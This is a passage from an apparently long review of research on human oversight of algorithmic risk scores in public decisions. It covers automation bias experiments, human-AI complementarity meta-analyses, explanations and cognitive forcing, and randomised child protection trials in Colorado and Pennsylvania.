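Nearly all of the citizens' bias appeared when they thought consultants had produced the score. When they thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point. The groups were too small to establish that the source made a difference, but the figures do not support Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's prediction that an algorithm would worsen the bias by making it seem objective. Earlier American experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen had found that lay people relied more on a risk score when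 it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Those experiments did not include a human adviser for comparison, so they could not show whether the use of an algorithm affected the bias.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants had learned from the scandal to watch for discrimination. The civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly since they received the survey through a panel linked to the government. Either way, the result does not show how Dutch officials treated families before the scandal.

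### What the comparison with a human adviser leaves open

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow a machine more than they would follow a human expert who gave the same advice, which is a narrower question than automation bias. An official who accepted all advice from both without judging it would be deferring too much, but the comparison would show no difference.

Few people in these experiments followed either source of advice, and some of those who did may not have been deferring at all. In the first experiment, 11.5 per cent of the algorithm group dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, and 11.2 per cent dismissed the one teacher whom neither the score nor the assessment had ranked last. Every participant saw a score, so we cannot know how many would have dismissed the lowest scorer without one.

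The experiments also had no right answer, so they show which evidence people preferred but not whether they chose the better teachers. If the score really was 95 per cent accurate, the large majority who went against it may have shown algorithm aversion, but they judged well if they had good reason to doubt that figure or to prefer the view of someone who knew the teachers.

The conflict was also unusually easy to see, since a single table showed the scores beside the assessments. An official with a risk score usually has to search a long file for contrary evidence, and may not bother once the score makes the case look settled. Participants made one hypothetical decision, with no queue of cases and no manager who might later ask why they had ignored a warning. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that automation bias is well documented in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable systems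 every day. They think officials might also become more deferential as they get used to tools that usually work.

### What front-line staff say they do

Snow's 2021 article *From satisficing to artificing* describes interviews with 13 people in British and American children's services about their use of three algorithmic tools, one of which simply applied fixed rules. Nine combined the tool's output with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it; some did more than one of these. One worker said that a risk score of 20 on a case they had planned to close "makes me think again".

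The worker who deferred had first told Snow that the tool's warning flags would not guide a decision. Snow then described a hypothetical case in which the worker had met a child and had no concerns, but the tool raised five flags. The worker said they would investigate immediately. Snow suspects that this was caution more than deference, because an investigation is the safer choice for a worker who fears missing abuse. Nobody described closing a worrying case because of a low score, which would have been clearer evidence of deference.

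People who combined the tool with their own judgement generally knew what data it used and what it predicted. They accepted that human judgement has limits, thought the tool was useful and had been able to suggest improvements. Those who ignored it often misunderstood it. Some believed it could not take case notes into account, although both AI tools did. One had visited a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned there that the child had died.

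People also trusted the tool more when it agreed with them, which Snow regards as a poor reason to trust it. An official who accepts the tool's advice only when they already agree with it cannot learn from it. Seven of the nine people who combined the two sources showed signs of bias when doing so. Some, for instance, would treat a low-risk child more cautiously because a similar case had gone wrong the week before.

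Thirteen interviews cannot show how common deference is, and five of the people interviewed were not yet using the tool in their work. People may also defer without noticing, as the worker with the five flags seems to have done.

### When does a person with AI beat both?

Researchers can test whether advice improves decisions only if they know the right answers. They can then compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to achieve complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone.

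Suppose an official and an algorithmic tool each assess the same 100 cases at a welfare office. Both are right in 60 cases, only the tool in 20, only the official in 10, and neither in 10. The official alone would get 70 right, and always following the tool would get 80 right. An official who always knew when to follow the tool would get 90 right.

Let *a* be the share of the tool's 20 cases in which the official follows it, and *b* the share of the official's 10 cases in which they override it. The total number of correct decisions is then

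60 + 20*a* + 10*b*

which is more than 80 only if *b* > 2(1 − *a*). An official who follows the tool in 90 per cent of the cases where only it is right loses two of those cases, and so must override it in more than 20 per cent of the cases where only the official is right. If the official follows it in only 70 per cent, they lose six cases and must override it in more than 60 per cent. An official who follows it in half of them or fewer cannot beat the tool, even by catching every one of its mistakes.

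This also shows why counting overrides is a poor way to judge oversight. An official who overrides the tool five times, three times rightly and twice wrongly, gets 81 cases right. Another who overrides it five times and is wrong every time gets 75. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, so an agency that considers some mistakes worse than others would have to weight the cases.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by an average of 0.23 (95 per cent confidence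 interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). For example, one research team gave people an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each of two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was below the AI's own accuracy. They classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though their data cannot confirm this.

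Human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better predictor, as agencies expect their tools to be. This supports Green's doubts about human review. However, the comparison with the AI alone is relevant only if the agency could properly let the AI decide. A child protection agency that must have a person decide should compare its staff with and without the tool. On that comparison, the gains were largest when the AI was the stronger partner (g = 0.74). The experiments also measured agreement with a known answer, so they provide little evidence about choices such as how much risk justifies entering a family's home.

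More capable models have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI. The October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the results closely resemble the 2024 findings, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

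One reason is that people may have few errors to catch. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The model got 68.9 per cent right, and the majority answer among the people who saw each question was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The people were right and the model wrong in only 8.9 per cent of cases. If that figure also counts majority answers, only the model was right in about 28 per cent. To match the model's accuracy, someone who followed it in 90 per cent of the cases where only the model was right would have to catch about 31 per cent of the errors that people could catch, compared with 20 per cent in the welfare office example. The model's confidence was little help in finding its errors, because it was about the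 same for right and wrong answers.

Experiments may also underestimate what people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment gave participants about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. Human–AI pairs did slightly better than whichever of the two was stronger alone when there was feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when there was none (g = −0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero. Staff in public offices often work without feedback too. A social worker who closes a file may never hear what happened to the child, or may hear years later if something goes badly wrong.

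### Explanations

Explanations are the most popular remedy for blind trust in AI, and some of the laws described earlier give people a right to one. That right may be reason enough to provide them, but they do little to improve officials' decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments in which 7,706 people received AI advice with or without an explanation. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain was 0.05 in the most rigorous studies, which could be due to chance, and 0.28 in the least rigorous. No type of explanation did reliably better than the others.

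Explanations can also lead people to accept wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. That condition holds for Schmitz and Bryson's example of software that marks where two documents disagree, but not for most risk scores. Amsterdam's Smart Check could show that an applicant's assets had raised the score, but a caseworker would still have had to investigate the application to find out whether anything was wrong.

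Feedback may determine whether explanations help. Berger and colleagues found that pairs who received explanations without feedback did clearly worse than the stronger partner alone (g = −0.31). Pairs who received both tended to do better than the stronger partner (g = 0.3), but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. No experiment in the set gave feedback to only some of its participants, so another difference between the studies could explain the contrast.

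### Deciding first, pausing and answering questions

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept advice, an approach that researchers call cognitive forcing. The simplest version requires officials to record their own decision before they see the system's. According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions.

The main drawback of cognitive forcing is that people dislike it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about writing with AI, notes that in earlier research, the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also tire people and make their work worse. If an agency adds such a step to every case, staff might type in anything to get past it.

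Forcing has also failed in a setting close to the work of courts. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among participants who do not much enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models, adds that forcing sometimes makes automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who stop paying attention after too many alerts.

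Making people pause before they answer is less demanding. In the experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered questions with an AI assistant's help and reported how far they trusted it as they went. Whenever their trust rose above 8 out of 10, the system showed its recommendation and then made them wait ten seconds before they could answer. With this delay, they relied on the AI more appropriately and got more answers right. Showing the words "AI is thinking" for ten seconds when trust was low did not persuade sceptical users to take good advice more often. Waiting ten seconds per case adds little work for an office, but the design works only if staff keep reporting their trust honestly.

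A system can also ask questions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider explicitly why the AI's suggestion might be mistaken than when they saw an ordinary explanation. Because this question is the same every time, an official could learn to answer it without thinking. A language model could instead ask about the particular file, such as why a note about an earlier injury did not change the decision. *Who Does What?* lists such guiding questions among the ways to use a language model, but there is still little evidence on whether they improve decisions. Most tests of cognitive forcing have used single recommendations, and a chatbot that can reply to an official's doubts over several turns may be harder to resist.

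### Evidence without a recommendation

Most decision-support tools recommend an answer and give reasons for it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against several possibilities and leaves the conclusion to the person. For a benefit application, such a system might list the facts that suggest undeclared income and the facts that suggest an honest mistake, without giving a score.

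Experiments have had mixed results on whether this helps. In two experiments described in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who received evidence for each possibility made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice than people who received a recommendation with an explanation. They were also slightly more likely to reject good advice. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the calculation above. In the welfare office, each extra case lost by ignoring a correct tool cancels one gained by catching an error, and cases where only the tool is right are twice as common as cases where only the official is right.

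*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Participants had to ask to see the evidence, and they made little use of it. That may explain the difference, and it suggests that a busy official would not read a list of counterarguments unless it was already on the screen.

Xu and colleagues tried something similar with a language model, GPT-5-mini. On the questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, marginally above the model's own 37.7. But most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions rather than catching the model's mistakes. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

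### Dividing the work

In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person chose between the two answers. An agency could instead give each the parts of the task it does better. Only three of the 106 experiments tried this, too few to establish a benefit. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs who divided the work did better, both against people alone and against the stronger partner, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

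Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini split each difficult question into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about and pass the rest to people. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that required looking up facts and by 25 points on questions about long texts. It did not rise on questions about whether someone was being deceptive, probably because splitting up a conversation by topic removes the clues to a speaker's intentions. A social worker deciding whether a caller is telling the truth would face the same difficulty.

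## Risk scores in child protection

Three American counties have randomly given child protection staff a risk score for some families and withheld it for others. These trials are closer to real public decisions than the experiments with imaginary school boards, because professionals were deciding about actual children and researchers could check how the children fared. In one Colorado county, children had fewer hospital visits of kinds linked to maltreatment when staff could see the score, although staff did not investigate high-scoring families more often than before.

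### How the score fits into the decision

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, at the morning meetings where social workers choose which reported families to investigate. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at Auckland University of Technology, built the tool. Its developers trained a model on about 500,000 records of reported children from across the state, dating from 2010 to 2014, to predict whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. They used LASSO regression, which drops predictors that add little. Given one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the model gives the removed child a higher score about 76 per cent of the time.

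The model uses several hundred facts about the household but not race, ethnicity or disability. Most of its predictive power comes from the family's earlier contact with the agency. It does not use the new allegation, because the text of incoming calls never reaches the state's servers. The score therefore summarises the family's past, and the team has to judge the new allegation on its own.

The predicted chance of removal rises steeply near the top of the scale, from below 0.5 per cent at a score of 1 to 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. The screen shows these percentages, but workers seem to have discussed only the score out of 20. A team could therefore read a 15 as three-quarters of the maximum risk, when the predicted chance of removal is less than a third of that for a 20.

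In the meeting, one person reads the report of the call aloud. Another, usually the supervisor, then opens the tool, which lists a score for each child and displays the highest most prominently. The team discusses the family until it reaches a unanimous decision. Under state law, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score, and it may not investigate a high-scoring family if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Managers encouraged workers to consult the score but did not penalise them for ignoring it. The 73 per cent consultation rate counts only the scores that workers wrote down, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher.

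### The effect on children's injuries

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children, who appeared in 2,832 reports. The software randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or withheld, and families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. Grimon and Mills then matched the children to statewide hospital records. These records are a better test than the agency's files, because a change in how the agency works cannot by itself change how many broken bones hospitals treat.

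The main measure, a harm index, combines six counts of hospital visits: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries, and diagnoses of maltreatment. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, but the p-value of 0.068 is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 per cent to a fall of about 40 per cent.

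Earlier versions of the paper reported a 29 per cent fall in injuries, based on a smaller sample of 3,431 children whom the researchers could follow for longer. They had a sensible reason to use this sample, since children who entered the trial in its last months had little time to be injured, and including them makes any benefit look smaller. But Grimon and Mills had not registered this choice in advance, and the February 2026 version reports the full sample instead. Researchers who choose a sample after seeing the data can unintentionally pick the one that makes their result look stronger, so the lower, full-sample figure is the better one to use.

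The largest effect was on the worst-off children. The share in the top 1 per cent of the harm index fell by about 60 per cent (p = 0.004), and this group included most of the children whom doctors had diagnosed as maltreated. The finding is important if it is right, but it amounts to about 20 fewer children, and Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison in advance either. They calculate that preventing the maltreatment of 20 children would save public services about 1.25 million dollars, while the tool cost about 280,000 dollars to build and run for two years. They acknowledge that many of these children may have been victims before the trial.

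Two checks make the result more believable. Total hospital visits did not change, so parents do not seem to have avoided hospitals out of fear of another report. There was no benefit in the 11 per cent of cases where a team tried to open a score but could not find it.

Errors in the randomisation software, which the tool's developers ran, weaken the trial's evidence. The software overwrote the assignments of 238 children, so Grimon and Mills had to leave them out, and it later moved 80 others from the group without scores to the group with them. Assigning all 80 the lowest possible level of harm shrinks the fall in the index to 0.041, which is no longer clearly different from zero (p = 0.10). The trial is still good evidence that the score helped, but another trial of the same size could easily have shown no clear effect.

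### What the teams did differently

Teams investigated about 30 per cent of families with or without the tool, and a high score made an investigation no more likely, so extra investigations of high-scoring families do not explain the result. The agency already knew many of the high-scoring families. Within the previous year, it had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the top score, and another visit to them might have achieved little.

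Teams with scores got better at choosing which families to visit. Because the software assigned families at random, the children in both groups faced the same danger on average before anyone acted. Among children whose cases were closed without a visit, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, which suggests that those teams closed safer cases (the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10). Investigators also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had a score, compared with 6 per cent when it did not. The investigators did not have the tool, so they were probably not just looking harder.

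Notes from the meetings suggest how this happened. When teams had a score, they were more likely to mention siblings or custody arrangements (up 4.1 percentage points from 59 per cent) and to use words about time and urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (up 4.3 points from 65 per cent). Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed since the last report. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained question marks or words like "unclear".

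This account is plausible but not well established. The shifts in wording are small, the researchers chose which words to count, and hurried notes are a poor record of a conversation. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any number, whatever its value, would have reminded a team to think about the family's history.

If the account is right, the score informed decisions but hardly served as a recommendation. An auditor who checked only whether decisions followed the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

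### Which children benefited?

Without the tool, some groups of children suffered more harm than others. Grimon and Mills estimate that it closed more than half of each gap:

| Group, compared with all other children | Children in the group | Gap in the harm index without the tool | Estimated reduction in the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 170 | 0.38 | 62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children | 816 | 0.18 | 82% | 0.16 |
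| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | 80% | 0.10 |
| Children in families receiving food assistance | 2,977 | 0.11 | 55% | 0.17 |

The percentages are large, but none of the four changes is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported that the four together were highly significant. Grimon and Mills have withdrawn that result, which arose because a command in their statistics software mishandled the variables.

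The tool may also have reduced needless investigations of Black families. When teams had no access to the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 43 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with below-median scores. Access to the tool reduced that gap by 40 points (p = 0.03). Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype.

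They describe the reasoning with a simple model. A worker wants to know a child's true risk, *r*, but sees only a noisy impression of it, *m*. The worker's best estimate lies between that impression and the average risk, α, that they associate with such children:

estimate = (1 − γ)α + γ*m*

Here γ measures how reliable the impression is, from 0 to 1. Suppose a worker thinks the average risk is 10 on some scale and this child seems to be a 4. If γ is 0.5, the estimate is 7. If better information raises γ to 0.75, the estimate falls to 5.5. As the impression of the child becomes more reliable, the worker's beliefs about the group affect the estimate less.

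The evidence for this effect comes from very few children. The agency's records list only 170 of the 4,681 as Black, in a county whose population is 92 per cent white. Split by score and by access to the tool, they form four groups. The smallest has 23 children, so a single decision can change its rate by more than four points. Siblings share a decision, so there are even fewer independent cases. In the analysis they had registered in advance, Grimon and Mills used the whole 20-point scale instead of splitting it at the median, and found a smaller effect of 23 points, with a standard error of 20. Across Black children of all scores, investigations fell by 13 points, with a standard error of 11. A county with a large Black population could reasonably test the idea, but it should not count on the same result.

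### Would the tool have done better alone?

Because the trial could not legally let the tool decide alone, Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They used the families whose scores the teams had not seen and sorted them into four cases:

1. Where the team and the tool would both have investigated, the child's actual outcome stands.
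2. Where both would have closed the case, the actual outcome also stands.
3. Where the team investigated but the tool would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This assumption favours the tool.
4. Where the team closed the case but the tool would have investigated, they assumed that a visit would have reduced the child's harm, *y*, by some amount *R*, but not below the minimum possible level, *H*. The assumed outcome is the larger of *y* − *R* and *H*.

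*R* is unknown, so the analysis uses a range of values. Teams with the tool did better than the tool alone for any *R* below one standard deviation, which is a very large effect. The gap in harm between children in foster care and other children is about half that size. However, the difference between the teams and the tool was not statistically significant. The trial therefore provides stronger evidence that the score improves workers' performance than it does for complementarity, which also requires workers with the score to do better than the tool alone.

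A county might instead leave most decisions to its teams but require a visit whenever a child scores 20. Without the tool, children with this score whose cases the teams closed later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a compulsory visit might have protected some of them. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1. The teams were apparently already finding most of the high-scoring children who needed a visit, so a compulsory rule would add little protection and require many more investigations.

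The estimates of equal treatment depend on fewer assumptions. Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams' decisions did, with no sign that it would have reduced harm to them more.

### A different result in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a risk score alongside the usual records. Foster care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

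In Colorado the score had no detectable effect on foster care placements or the number of later reports. One likely reason for the difference is who saw the score. The Colorado tool was available only in the morning meeting, and the investigators who could recommend removing a child did not have it. In Northampton the score went to supervisors, whose closer scrutiny of a case could affect what the agency did next. It may also matter that a Colorado team had to agree unanimously after a discussion, where a member alarmed by a high score would hear what others knew about the family. Colorado's managers had also used examples to train staff not to decide on the score alone.

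The two scores may also have measured slightly different things. When Northampton County announced its tool, which the same New Zealand centre developed, The Valley Ledger's *Centre for Social Data Analytics to develop a Decision Aid Tool* described a score for the long-term likelihood of "future involvement by child welfare", a broader outcome than removal from home.

It is harder to tell whether Northampton's children were better off. Later reports may have fallen because parents stopped hurting their children. The placements themselves may also explain part of the fall, since a teacher has less reason to report parents whose child no longer lives with them. Removal from home can harm a child too. Hospital records like those in Colorado would help to separate these possibilities. Both trials show that a score can change results while staff keep their discretion, but an agency that buys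 such a tool can't assume it will see fewer injuries and no extra removals, as Colorado did.

### How caseworkers argue with a score

Neither trial shows what people say to each other when they see a score. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The county had recently introduced a tool from the same developers and had randomly chosen which teams could see the scores. The meetings covered 207 reports.

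Teams welcomed scores that matched what they already thought. They remarked that such a score "makes sense" and moved on, and no one in the transcripts questioned one. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a 12. This is a reasonable complaint about the tool's design, since a team must either investigate or close the case and a 12 does not clearly support either choice.

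Teams had their longest discussions when a score contradicted their judgment, but they usually discussed what was wrong with the score. Caseworkers sometimes guessed the score before looking. One guessed 8, learned that it was 15, and said, "I'm gonna stick with 8." Caseworkers objected that the tool gave too much weight to old events and to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, and that it left out information they had, such as that a family was already seeing a social worker.

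Some of these objections were sound. The Douglas tool, like the other Colorado one, did not use the current report, so it could not reflect a recent divorce or injury. Other objections were mistaken. Caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted not reading the material. A worker who does not know what went into a score can explain away any disagreement with it, whether or not the explanation is true.

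Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a high score changed. In the first, a team had meant to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing the score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously. In the second, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case. Both times, the score led people to look again at evidence they already had, as a good collaborator would.

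Across all the reports, scores and decisions were not significantly associated (p = 0.72). Eiermann and colleagues take this to confirm that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because decisions did not follow scores in Grimon and Mills's trial either, yet children's outcomes improved. In the full Douglas trial, access to the tool also made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

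The timing of the score may explain part of the contrast. Douglas teams opened it after discussing the report and reaching a first view, while the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial saw it before their discussion. Asking people to decide first is a standard defence against automation bias, but in Douglas County it may have led teams to give the score too little weight because they already had a position to defend. No trial has yet compared the two orders in child protection, and the counties differed in other ways. The workers in Grimon and Mills's trial had helped to design their tool and knew what data it used, and the Douglas recordings come from the first months of a new system.

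### When the score was wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a rare test of whether staff notice a faulty score. The tool it introduced in August 2016 originally combined two models. One predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again. The hotline worker saw the highest score from either model for any child in the report, so scores of 15 for a repeat report and 17 for placement appeared as 17. If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

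Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had been producing wrong scores. Database searches sometimes returned a zero when the family did have a relevant record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Decisions had moved closer to the tool's scores after its launch, so workers were paying attention to it. But they followed it less often when the score was wrong, and they avoided missing cases that it had scored too low.

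This is the clearest evidence from an office that staff can override a tool in the right cases, but there are limits to how far the result extends. Many of the errors were small. Workers could also open the records the tool was meant to summarise, and someone who sees five earlier reports in a file has good reason to distrust a low score. They would have found it much harder to spot a score that was calculated correctly but was misleading because of how the developers had built the model. The study also counts an override as correct when it agrees with the recalculated score, which is only a prediction and does not show what happened to the child.

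Workers showed a slight automation bias in the cases that needed a supervisor's approval. The approval requirement may have encouraged this, because a worker who disagreed with a high score had to persuade a supervisor, while one who followed it could simply open an investigation. An agency that wants independent judgement could require a reason for both decisions or for neither.

### Is the tool predicting danger or the agency?

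A common objection to these tools is that removal from home is something the agency does. A model that predicts it may learn the agency's past habits, including its prejudices. The problem is easiest to see if one splits the outcome into two steps:

P(removed) = P(investigated) × P(removed | investigated)

Suppose 10 per cent of the children reported from each of two neighbourhoods are in serious danger, and the agency removes every such child it finds. If it investigates every report from the first neighbourhood but only half of those from the second, the removal rates in its records would be 10 and 5 per cent. A model trained on those records would estimate twice the risk for children from the first neighbourhood, although the danger is the same in both.

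Developers have responded by checking the scores against data from outside the agency. In Grimon and Mills's trial, children with higher scores had more hospital visits linked to maltreatment, and this held within the main racial, gender and income groups. The score therefore measures more than the agency's habits. But scores can rise with danger in every group and still overstate it for one of them, so this check does not show that a score of 12 indicates the same danger for a Black child as for a white child.

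The other outcomes a model could predict also have faults. Allegheny County's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Its later models predict only removal. A model that predicted injuries treated in hospital would use an outcome the agency does not influence, but it would miss neglected children who never reach a hospital.

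The problem could also grow over time. If staff remove more high-scoring children because of their scores, as Northampton's supervisors may have done, the new records will make the scores look more accurate than they were. If a developer then retrained the model on those records, its new scores would partly reflect the influence of the old ones. Colorado's teams did not investigate high-scoring families more often, so their decisions would distort the data much less.

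### Do the records count poverty as risk?

Families who depend on public services leave more traces in government databases. According to the Associated Press (2017), Allegheny's tool drew on records of public benefits, mental health care, drug and alcohol treatment, and time in jail. Parents who pay for private counselling may have the same troubles and leave no such record. This concern about uneven records is consistent with the estimate that relying on Colorado's tool alone would have led to investigations of more low-income children.

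Supporters can reply that social workers read many of the same records without a tool, and that poorer children in the Colorado trial suffered more harm. FREOPP's *Recognize* (2026), a think-tank paper, argues that agencies should use more of the data they hold, such as emergency room visits, domestic violence incidents and earlier reports that staff closed. It says agencies have enough data but cannot use it quickly and consistently enough to protect children.

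More data may improve a prediction but make the tool less useful to the people who work with it. Grimon and Mills think that limiting their tool to family history may have helped. Workers knew they had to judge the new allegation themselves, which gave them a reason to keep thinking. A tool that covered everything might have been more accurate, but its users would have found it harder to say what they could add. Adding records from public services would also widen the difference between families who use those services and families who can pay for private ones.

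### What parents can find out

Parents have little chance to contest a score. When a Colorado team sends an investigator, that person normally has no score to show them. The Associated Press reported in 2017 that Allegheny County also withheld scores from investigators to avoid biasing them. Withholding scores is a sensible protection against prejudice, but it leaves the one official who talks to the parents unable to explain a number that may have helped prompt the visit. Even the Colorado teams were not told why a score was high or low, and the developers and the county have agreed not to disclose which factors the final model uses.

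Agencies can partly answer the concern that risk scores are opaque. In Colorado, the score cannot legally justify an investigation, so the agency needs other evidence, which parents can respond to when the investigator visits. People who did not have the tool later decide whether to remove the child. By contrast, a judge cited Eric Loomis's risk score when sentencing him.

The answer is less convincing when the data are wrong. For a while, Allegheny's software counted some families' records as zero, and no parent could have discovered this. A record that wrongly listed a violent former partner as a member of the household could similarly raise a score. An agency could tell the families it investigates that it used a score and which records went into it, and let them correct mistakes. This would cost little and would not require parents to understand the model. Families whose cases the agency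 closes without investigating would still not be told about the score, but they would also not be investigated.

### Why some agencies have given up such tools

Illinois dropped its predictive tool. An Associated Press investigation links such decisions to questions about whether the tools are reliable and whether they harden racial disparities. It also reports that Carnegie Mellon University researchers found that Allegheny's tool, in its first years, flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for a "mandatory" neglect investigation. Social workers disagreed with its scores about a third of the time.

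Their disagreement with the tool appears to have limited disparities. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* finds that staff who had the tool made decisions that were much less unequal, by race and by income, than its scores alone would have produced. The tool made no significant difference to these disparities compared with the period before its launch. Two other evaluations, which Grimon and Mills cite, found that racial disparities in Allegheny fell. Safe and Stable Futures, a group that promotes such tools, uses the favourable findings in slides for North Carolina's legislature and presents a reduction in disparities as an established result, although the evidence is mixed.

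When an agency drops its tool, its staff again decide without a score, and their decisions can be unequal too. In the Colorado trial, when teams had no score, Black children were 19 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with the same predicted risk. That estimate also comes from a small number of children, but few agencies have measured disparities in their own staff's decisions before deciding whether to buy or abandon a tool.

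## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Risk scores have shown less benefit in courts than in one Colorado county's child protection service, where teams made better choices about which families to visit when they could see a score. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review mostly American research on bail, sentencing and parole, and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Judges often override the scores, and the research gives no sign that they rely on them too much. This should reassure people who worry about automation bias, but it doesn't show whether judges override the scores in the right cases.

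### The Dane County trial

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge holds a hearing to decide how the person will await trial. The judge can release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require a cash deposit before release. Those who cannot pay the deposit stay in jail. By law, the judge is to consider the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, as well as the person's ties to the community.

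The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for bail hearings, uses nine factors about a person's age and criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. It rates the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags some people for risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these results with other considerations, such as the county's resources, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. Anyone can look up how the PSA works, whereas the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret.

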